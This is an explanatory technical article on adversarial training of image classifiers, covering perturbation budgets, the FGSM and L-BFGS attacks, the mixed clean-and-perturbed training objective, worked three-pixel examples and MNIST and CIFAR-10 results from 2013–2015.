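# Adversarial training of image classifiers: generating adversarial examples inside the minibatch loop

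## Image classifiers, small perturbations and the terms of an attack

Adversarial training trains image classifiers so that small, deliberate changes to an image do not make them mislabel it. It adds one step to the ordinary training loop. After drawing a minibatch, a small random batch of labelled images, the program shifts each image's pixels slightly in a direction that raises the current network's error. It keeps the correct labels and updates the network on the shifted images, then repeats the process with the next minibatch and the updated network. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the method among the most promising defences against manipulated inputs, but notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

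### Loss and gradients

A classifier here is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. In the notation used here, x is the pixel values, y is the correct label, and θ is the weights, the adjustable numbers (often millions of them) that determine how the network turns pixels into probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1.

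Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to lower the average loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights contains one number per weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes this gradient on one minibatch at a time and moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses settings typical of current work on adversarial training, with 128 images per minibatch and an initial learning rate (the factor that scales each step) of 0.1.

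Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by working backwards through the layers. It can continue past the first layer to the pixels, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one number per pixel value. An attack can use this gradient to change the image in a way that raises the loss, while the weights stay fixed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks as "undoing training". Adversarial training uses both gradients in each cycle, first changing the image to raise the loss and then updating the weights to lower it.

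### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named images "adversarial examples" if they had been deliberately and almost imperceptibly changed to make a network mislabel them. Random changes of similar size do far less harm. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) caused no errors in one of their handwritten-digit classifiers, which had two hidden layers of 200 units. Perturbations found by a deliberate search reduced the same network's accuracy to zero, with an average distortion of 0.065. An unmodified image from the dataset is a clean example, and clean accuracy is accuracy on such images.

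Keeping the original label on a changed image makes sense only if the change does not alter the image's true class. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) assume that this holds for changes that are small by some chosen measure. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. For images, the usual measure is the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry in the perturbation δ. A budget of ε then means |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, so an attacker may change all the values by the full ε at once. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, a large change at one pixel would leave less for the others. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use because they are precise and because a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more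 realistic conditions too.

Most experiments use one of three public image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 grey-scale pixels. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, truck and airplane. Each pixel has three colour values, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these in at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

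Researchers report ε on two scales. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many programs divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second. Under that budget, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 252 can fall to 244 but rise only to 255, because the attacker has to clip the result to the valid range.

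*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the MNIST budget on the 0–1 scale, as ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 budget on the 0–255 scale, as ε = 8. On the 0–255 scale, the MNIST budget is 76.5, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by writing every L∞ budget as a fraction of 255. Its smallest nonzero budget is 0.1/255, a shift too small for an 8-bit image file to store, and its largest is 55/255.

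Even on the same scale, a given ε can degrade images in one dataset much more than in another. According to Carlini and colleagues, people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, whereas noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

### The worst-case loss

Once someone has fixed the budget, the worst-case loss of a network on an image x with label y is

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

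The worst-case loss on an image is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Adversarial training tries to lower its average over the data, whereas ordinary training lowers the average loss on the clean images. With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the classifier assigns more than half the probability to the correct class. If the worst-case loss on an image is below that value, no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class.

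The maximum is hard to find. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 whole numbers, so as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ images lie within the budget of a single photograph. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

Attackers and the training program therefore use the pixel gradient to search for an approximate maximum. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps like this, bringing the perturbation back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Both methods return a δ within the budget, so the loss they reach is a lower bound on the true maximum.

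During adversarial training, a perturbation affects the network's update only if the program's search finds it. A network can therefore resist the attack used in its training and still fail against a stronger attack that finds harmful perturbations the search missed.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters, and so can compute the pixel gradient directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on another network and uses them against the target. This works because different networks share some of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations transferred even between networks trained on separate halves of the MNIST training set.

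Perturbations built for one network are usually less effective against another. Those that Szegedy and colleagues built for a network with 200-unit layers made that network mislabel every image, but made a similar network with 100-unit layers mislabel only 20.3%. Perturbations built for the 100-unit network made the 200-unit network mislabel 6.6%.

The terms for these two cases vary in meaning, so a reader can't tell from the label alone what the attacker could do. NIST uses "black-box" for an attacker who may be able to send queries to the model but knows little or nothing else about it, and "gray-box" for everything between that and full knowledge. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses "black-box" for attacks that rely on transfer.

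When testing a defence, Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about how it works. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its method. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, hold that the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds equally often on both.

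A white-box attacker can do everything that an outsider can, including transfer attacks. A network that is truly robust to white-box attacks is therefore also robust to transfer attacks, but the converse does not hold. In a test, however, a particular gradient-based attack can succeed less often than a transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a warning that the network's pixel gradient is misleading (gradient masking) and that the white-box score overstates the network's robustness.

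### Why a robust accuracy needs its attack and its budget

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives a strict definition of robust accuracy: the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can check every perturbation, so the robust accuracy reported in papers is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this measured figure is an upper bound on the strict one, because someone may devise a stronger attack.

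Certification methods can prove, for some test images, that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on accuracy against the worst perturbations within the budget. Carlini and colleagues note that each proof applies only to the specific image tested.

A classifier's accuracy on clean images does not indicate how robust it is to attack. Salvatore and colleagues report that a conventional WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that researchers use as a common test.

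How much the choice of attack matters is plain from the scores that Mądry and colleagues published for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with ε = 8 throughout:

| Attack | Network on which the attacker computed the perturbations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
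| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

The network misclassifies more than half the test images when the attacker has its parameters and takes twenty steps. The 86.0% figure is accurate, but quoted alone it would make the network look almost immune.

Measured accuracy also depends on the perturbation budget. *DRIFT* (2025) reports PGD results for a defended image transformer, ViT-B/16, at five L∞ budgets. Accuracy falls from 76.13% at 2/255 to 68.25% at 8/255 and 58.62% at 20/255. The attacker in that test did not know about the defence, so these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and probably loose ones.

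With a perturbation budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, so no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against *Understanding adversarial training* (2015), in which Uri Shaham, Yutaro Yamada and Sahand Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. The score was that high because FGSM is a weak attack. A stronger one at that budget could have erased the images altogether.

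A robustness score is usable only if it is reported with the terms of the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives these for four ImageNet networks: an L∞ budget of 4/255, scores under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack, and a test set of 1,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet's validation set. The budget is half the 8/255 customary on CIFAR-10, so these scores are not comparable with the usual CIFAR-10 scores, even when the attack is the same. With 1,000 images, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead between two networks may be due to chance.

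## 2013–2014: from a costly search to a one-step formula

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples with a search that computed many gradients for every image, too many to repeat at each training step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a formula that needs only one gradient per image. They derived it from the theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. The formula is still in use, though the theory is now less widely accepted.

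### The L-BFGS search

Szegedy and colleagues started from an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here f(x + r) is the network's answer. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they replaced the condition on the label with a second term to minimise:

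minimise c·|r| + L(θ, x + r, l), with the pixel values again between 0 and 1.

The loss in this expression is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the size of r is penalized. If c is close to zero, the search reaches the label l with a needlessly large perturbation, and if c is too large, r stays so small that the network's label doesn't change. The method therefore had to search over c as well. The paper describes the aim as finding the smallest c that works, which looks like a slip, because a larger c gives a smaller r, and so the least distortion comes from the largest c that still produces the label l.

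For each value of c, the search ran box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is an optimisation method that chooses each step using an estimate of the function's curvature from recent gradients, and the box constraint keeps every pixel value within its range. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0–255 scale. The network labelled all the perturbed images printed in the paper as ostriches.

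Each step of L-BFGS takes at least one forward and one backward pass through the network. A search that tries ten values of c, with twenty steps for each, would compute 200 gradients for one image, or 12 million for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. Ordinary training would compute 60,000. The weights also change after every minibatch, so a perturbation that fooled the network earlier may no longer fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that training on adversarial examples had not been practical because this inner search took too much computation.

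### A pool of stored examples

Szegedy and colleagues trained on adversarial examples anyway by keeping a pool of them. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated examples and mixed the pool into the MNIST training set throughout training. With this method, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%. A network of that size had an error of 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

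The error improved only when they generated adversarial examples for the hidden layers as well as for the images. They treated a layer's output as an input, searched for a small change to it that made the layers above misclassify the image, and trained those layers on the result. They kept a separate pool of examples for each layer and alternated between the pools during training. In their first observations, examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than examples for the input or the lower layers.

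The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an error rate of 1.2% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The improvement over weight decay is probably real, but the lead over dropout could easily be due to chance. All these figures are for clean images. Szegedy and colleagues hoped to improve accuracy on new images, and they did not report an error rate on adversarial examples from a new search against the trained network. Their experiment introduced the idea of training on adversarial examples but did not show whether this protects a network from attack.

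### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues asked a different question from the one behind the L-BFGS search. They fixed the budget ε and looked for the perturbation within it that raises the loss most. Near an image x, a straight-line approximation to the loss is

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ,

where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The first term on the right does not depend on δ, so only g·δ matters. This is a sum with one product gᵢδᵢ for each pixel value. Under an L∞ budget the attacker can choose every δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, so the whole perturbation is

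δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values in g. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small its gᵢ, because moving it adds to the loss without reducing how far other pixels can move. Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation would be proportional to g itself.

Both standard references contain a small error here. The 2014 paper describes the approximation as one around the weights θ, although the attack changes the input x, not the weights. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, correctly places the approximation around x, but its printed formula omits the sign function. Without that function, most pixels would move by much less than the budget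 allows.

### A worked example with three pixels

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, is the simplest example of the method. With labels y = 1 and y = −1, the classifier computes a score w·x + b for an image x, where w has one weight per pixel and b is a constant. Its cross-entropy loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), with ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). The quantity y(w·x + b), called the margin, is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence in the correct label.

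Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), with label y = 1, weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0. The score is 1.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the margin is 1.2 and the loss is 0.263. The gradient with respect to the pixels is about (−0.46, 0.23, −0.12). FGSM uses only the signs, so with ε = 0.25 it lowers the first and third pixels by 0.25 and raises the second by the same amount:

| | Clean image | After FGSM |
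|---|---|---|
| Pixels | (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.35, 0.45, 0.15) |
| Margin | 1.2 | 0.325 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Loss | 0.263 | 0.544 |

The classifier still gives the right answer, though with less confidence. An attacker would need a budget above 1.2/3.5, or about 0.343, to change that answer.

No other perturbation within the budget does more damage to this classifier. The loss always rises as the margin falls, so the worst perturbation is the one that lowers the margin most. Pixel i can lower the margin by at most ε|wᵢ|, and FGSM achieves that at every pixel. The total drop is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 3.5. That gives 0.25 × 3.5 = 0.875, which is the fall from 1.2 to 0.325. The worst-case loss therefore has an exact formula:

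ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

The straight-line approximation underestimates the loss, predicting 0.466 instead of 0.544, because ζ curves upwards. The attack is still exact because the signs of the gradient stay the same however far the pixels move, which isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

The formula printed in the 2014 paper is ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), with y outside the bracket. For y = 1, this equals the worst-case loss. For y = −1, it reverses the sign of the ε term, so the perturbation lowers the loss instead of raising it. An image with label −1 and a score of −1.2 also has a margin of 1.2, so its worst-case loss is again 0.544, but the printed formula gives 0.118, below the clean loss of 0.263.

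### Why it differs from an L1 weight penalty

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an L1 weight penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss, with a fixed coefficient λ, to keep the weights small. In the worst-case loss, however, the term is inside ζ, where it is subtracted from the margin, and Goodfellow and colleagues point out that this changes how it behaves as training goes on.

With the weights above and λ = 0.25, the L1 penalty adds 0.875 to the loss of every image, whatever its margin. The FGSM perturbation adds 0.281 to the loss at a margin of 1.2. If a larger b raised the margin to 6, the same perturbation would add only about 0.003. Once the classifier is right by a wide enough margin, training on worst-case perturbations almost stops penalizing large weights, while the L1 penalty penalizes them as much as before. If the model never reaches such margins, adversarial training continues to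 penalize large weights, so a model too simple to fit its training data will fit them even worse.

With more than two classes, an L1 penalty overstates the danger further. It penalizes the weights of every class as if an attacker could perturb each class's score separately, but usually no single perturbation is the worst for all of them. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two methods on MNIST using maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an L1 penalty on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of that, and left the network with more than 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not help.

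### The linear explanation

Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial examples as "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image would almost never hit. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into a toy classifier that separates positive from negative numbers but swaps the two answers whenever the number is rational. It is practically never wrong on randomly drawn real numbers, even though each of them has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin noted that the comparison doesn't explain why training a network should produce such a strange function.

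Goodfellow and colleagues thought linearity was enough to explain adversarial examples. In a linear classifier with n pixels and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, with m = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, one pixel shifts the score by only about 0.0125, but all of them together shift it by 9.8. That is enough to turn a score of 5, or 99% confidence in the right class, into −4.8, or 99% confidence in the wrong one.

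The same sum explains why random noise does little harm. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, most contributions cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical shift is εm√n, which is 0.35 in this example, or 1/28 of the worst case.

Neural networks are not linear classifiers, but their designers have kept them close to linear because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation designed for a linear model should therefore damage a deep network as well, and tested this on networks without any defence:

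| Classifier | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images, so it is not comparable with the 8/255 of later work. An RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. It still mislabelled more than half the images, but with almost no confidence. Combining networks did not help much either. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when FGSM targeted the whole ensemble and 87.9% when it targeted only one member.

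They also moved single images along the direction of the FGSM perturbation. The scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly, and the wrong answers filled long, unbroken stretches of the line, which suggests that adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets.

### Later tests of the explanation

If networks learn roughly the same linear function, they should also make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. When the softmax classifier also made a mistake, it chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. They took this as evidence that linearity is a major cause of shared mistakes, though not the only one.

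The transfer results of Szegedy and colleagues from the year before fit this less well. Perturbations built for a lightly regularised linear classifier fooled the 100-unit network on only 2% of images, while slightly smaller perturbations built for the network itself fooled it every time. Perturbations built for a more strongly regularised linear classifier fooled the network on 35.9% of images, but they were also much larger. A deep network may be vulnerable in some of the same directions as a linear model, but evidently not all of them.

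Tanay and Griffin challenged the argument from dimension. They pointed out that adding pixels increases both the perturbation's effect on the score and the score of the clean image, so the ratio between the two can stay the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one misclassify 99% of the test digits required an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though one had 51 times as many pixels. This result rules out image resolution as a cause, but it is weaker evidence about dimension in general, because pixels filled in by interpolation mostly repeat information already in the small image.

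They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 image was random noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to ignore the noise. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also hesitate to classify that image. So a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs can be safe, depending on the data and the weights it learns.

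Their own explanation is boundary tilting. Images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier can tilt its boundary along a direction of little variation, so that the boundary runs close to all the images while still separating them correctly. In one of their calculations, a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed only 0.2% of the classifier's answers. When they corrupted 5% of the images in the black-and-white problem and let the classifier fit every one of them, its boundary tilted this way, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. They suspected that a non-linear form of the same overfitting affects deep networks, but conceded that they did not know how to regularise such networks well enough to prevent it.

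Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial perturbations contain information useful for classifying new images, which they should not if overfitting were the whole cause. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target class, perturbed it slightly so that a standard network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the original, clean test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 43.7% in a harder version, where every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

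Ilyas and colleagues concluded that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Different networks learn the same patterns, which would explain why perturbations transfer. They also made a training set restricted to the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust network. This result is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes adversarial examples to the near-linear design of networks, since the data had changed but the training method had not. The εmn sum could still describe how an attacker reverses such patterns with many small changes. Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes, and mention adversarial examples that exploit no useful features.

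In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In toy models, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, an image classifier of realistic size, they report only that adversarial training changes superposition, which leaves untested whether superposition causes vulnerability in a model of that size.

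Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in roughly 10 to 20. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation can move the image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension. This is a correlation, and even the most robust networks had sets of around 250 dimensions. Both groups write that the field has reached no consensus on the cause.

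Salvatore and colleagues also raise a simpler objection to the linear explanation. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find its maximum and further steps would not help. In practice they help a good deal. For example, PGD outperforms FGSM on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers found in 2017 that one-step training can itself make the linear approximation fail. On the undefended networks of 2014, the approximation was accurate enough for one gradient step to cause errors on most images, and the step was fast enough to repeat for every minibatch.

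## 2014–2015: training on clean and perturbed images together

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues built FGSM into the training loss, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight. On MNIST, they reported somewhat fewer errors on clean images and far fewer on FGSM-perturbed ones, though the evidence is stronger for one result than for the other.

### The mixed objective

For an image x with label y, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised

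α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and the second is the loss on its FGSM perturbation, with the same label. The constant α sets the balance between them, from ordinary training at α = 1 to training on adversarial examples alone at α = 0. Goodfellow and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments. This first guess worked well enough that they did not look for a better value.

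One update goes as follows:

1. Run the clean minibatch forward through the network and compute the loss on each image.
2. Backpropagate all the way to the pixels, which gives a gradient for each image.
3. Perturb every image with FGSM and keep its label.
4. Run the clean and the perturbed copies forward and backward to get the gradient of the mixed loss with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient, throw the perturbed images away and draw the next minibatch.

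The weights change only in step 5, so the attack in step 3 always targets the network that is about to learn from it.

As written, step 4 processes the clean images a second time. A program can avoid this by saving the weight gradients in step 2, because one backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the images. The update then takes two forward and two backward passes, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, accordingly expected training to take twice as long.

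Demyanov, Bailey and colleagues (2015) timed this training in *Invariant backpropagation*. With the mixed objective, one epoch (a full pass through the training images) took 2.66 seconds instead of 1.51 on MNIST (76% longer) and 5.40 seconds instead of 2.84 on CIFAR-10 (90% longer). Dropping the clean term lets the program skip the weight gradients for the clean images, which reduced the times to 2.28 and 4.78 seconds. Either way, the added time is tiny compared with that of an L-BFGS search.

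### Why each perturbation is new, and why it counts as fixed

The pixel gradient depends on the weights, so a perturbation that fools the network early in training may have little effect later. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM perturbations that fooled an ordinary maxout network on 89.4% of test images fooled an adversarially trained one on only 19.6%. A network trained on a fixed set of perturbed images would probably learn to classify most of them correctly and then gain little from seeing them again.

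Linear classifiers are an exception. Their FGSM perturbation depends only on the label and the signs of the weights, so it stays the same until a weight changes sign.

Changing the weights affects the adversarial loss by changing both the perturbed image and how the network classifies it. Backpropagation can't capture the change in the image through FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The program treats the perturbed image as a fixed input, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the weight update then doesn't account for how the attack will change with the weights.

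They also tried attacks that have a usable derivative, such as adding a scaled copy of the gradient without taking its sign. These improved clean accuracy much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, perturbed images to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible, which requires no labels. When they included the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights, it fluctuated so much that training no longer regularised the network effectively. Ignoring this derivative gave better accuracy on new data.

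Ignoring how the perturbation depends on the weights can still give the correct gradient. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that if δ* is the true worst perturbation, the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is almost everywhere the same as the derivative with δ* held fixed. At a maximum, shifting δ slightly within the budget brings no further first-order gain, so only the direct effect of the weights remains. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the worst-case loss can change as the weights change. The result applies exactly to a linear classifier, where FGSM finds the true maximum, but FGSM only approximates the maximum in a deep network, so the guarantee doesn't hold there.

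### One update of the three-pixel classifier

The logistic classifier from the previous section had weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0. With ε = 0.25, FGSM turned the image (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), whose label is 1, into (0.35, 0.45, 0.15). For an image with label 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(1 − p) times the image, where p is the probability of the correct class. The factor 1 − p is 0.2315 for the clean image and 0.4195 for the perturbed one. With α = 0.5, a learning rate of 1 and b held at zero, the weights change by

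0.5 × 0.2315 × (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.4195 × (0.35, 0.45, 0.15) ≈ (0.143, 0.118, 0.078).

The table compares this update with one on the clean image alone and one on the perturbed image alone:

| Training image | New weights | Clean margin | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the update) | (2, −1, 0.5) | 1.200 | 0.325 |
| Clean only | (2.139, −0.954, 0.593) | 1.330 | 0.408 |
| Half clean, half perturbed | (2.143, −0.882, 0.578) | 1.340 | 0.440 |
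| Perturbed only | (2.147, −0.811, 0.563) | 1.351 | 0.471 |

All three updates help, even the clean one, because a larger clean margin is harder for the attacker to overcome. They differ mainly in the second weight, which is negative. The attacker therefore raises the second pixel from 0.2 to 0.45, and training on this brighter pixel moves the weight further towards zero. The closer the weight is to zero, the less the attacker gains by changing that pixel. The clean update adds 0.185 to the sum of the absolute weights, compared with 0.021 for the perturbed-only update.

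Some of the advantage comes simply from a larger update, because the classifier is less confident on the perturbed image and the gradient there is larger. A single update doesn't show where each kind of training would end up. The signs of the weights also haven't changed, so FGSM would perturb this image the same way next time.

### Accuracy on clean images

Goodfellow and colleagues used a version of MNIST in which the network receives each digit as a list of 784 numbers, with no information about which pixels are neighbours. Adversarial training reduced the test error of a maxout network trained with dropout from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, which could easily be chance.

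They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and changed the rule for when to stop training. Ordinary training overfitted the larger network slightly and gave an error of 1.14%. Training of the original maxout network had stopped once its error on held-out clean images had not fallen for 100 epochs. With adversarial training, that error flattened out, but the error on adversarial versions of the held-out images did not, so they applied the stopping rule to the adversarial error instead. After choosing the number of epochs this way, they retrained on all 60,000 training images.

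Of five runs with different random seeds, four had an error rate of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. This was the best published result on this version of MNIST, although Goodfellow and colleagues called it statistically indistinguishable from a rival method's 0.79%. The improvement over 1.14% is probably real, since it amounts to about 36 images in 10,000. The improvement over the small network's 0.94% is only about 16 images and is much less certain.

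In other experiments from 2015, the benefit depended on the dataset and on how the images were preprocessed. Demyanov and colleagues trained on subsets of 10,000 images. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the error from 1.21% to 0.89%. On CIFAR-10 the error stayed at 34.7%, and the best ε was 0.0003, the smallest they tried, which barely perturbs the images. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of preprocessing. Adversarial training reduced the error from 14.50% to 13.62% when the images were whitened, which removes correlations between pixels, but raised it from 15.65% to 17.09% when they were simply rescaled.

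Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, offered a plausible explanation after their adversarially trained ImageNet network lost a little clean accuracy. Adversarial training may act as a regulariser, which would help a network that overfits a small dataset but hurt one that already struggles to fit its training images. This explains the MNIST results well enough, but CIFAR-10 is also small, and results there were mixed.

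### Resistance to FGSM

The effect on robustness was much larger. At ε = 0.25, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also exchanged perturbations between the two networks:

| Network on which they computed the perturbations | Error of the ordinary network | Error of the adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 40.9% | 17.9% |

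In the right-hand column, perturbations built for another network harmed the trained network slightly more than those built for the trained network itself, the reverse of the expected result. The gap is 170 images in 10,000, more than chance would normally produce. So FGSM, applied to the trained network's own gradient, missed some harmful perturbations within the same size limit. By the test that Carlini and colleagues later recommended, this is a faint warning sign of gradient masking.

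When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, it gave its wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the ordinary network. A system that rejects low-confidence answers would therefore still let most of these errors through.

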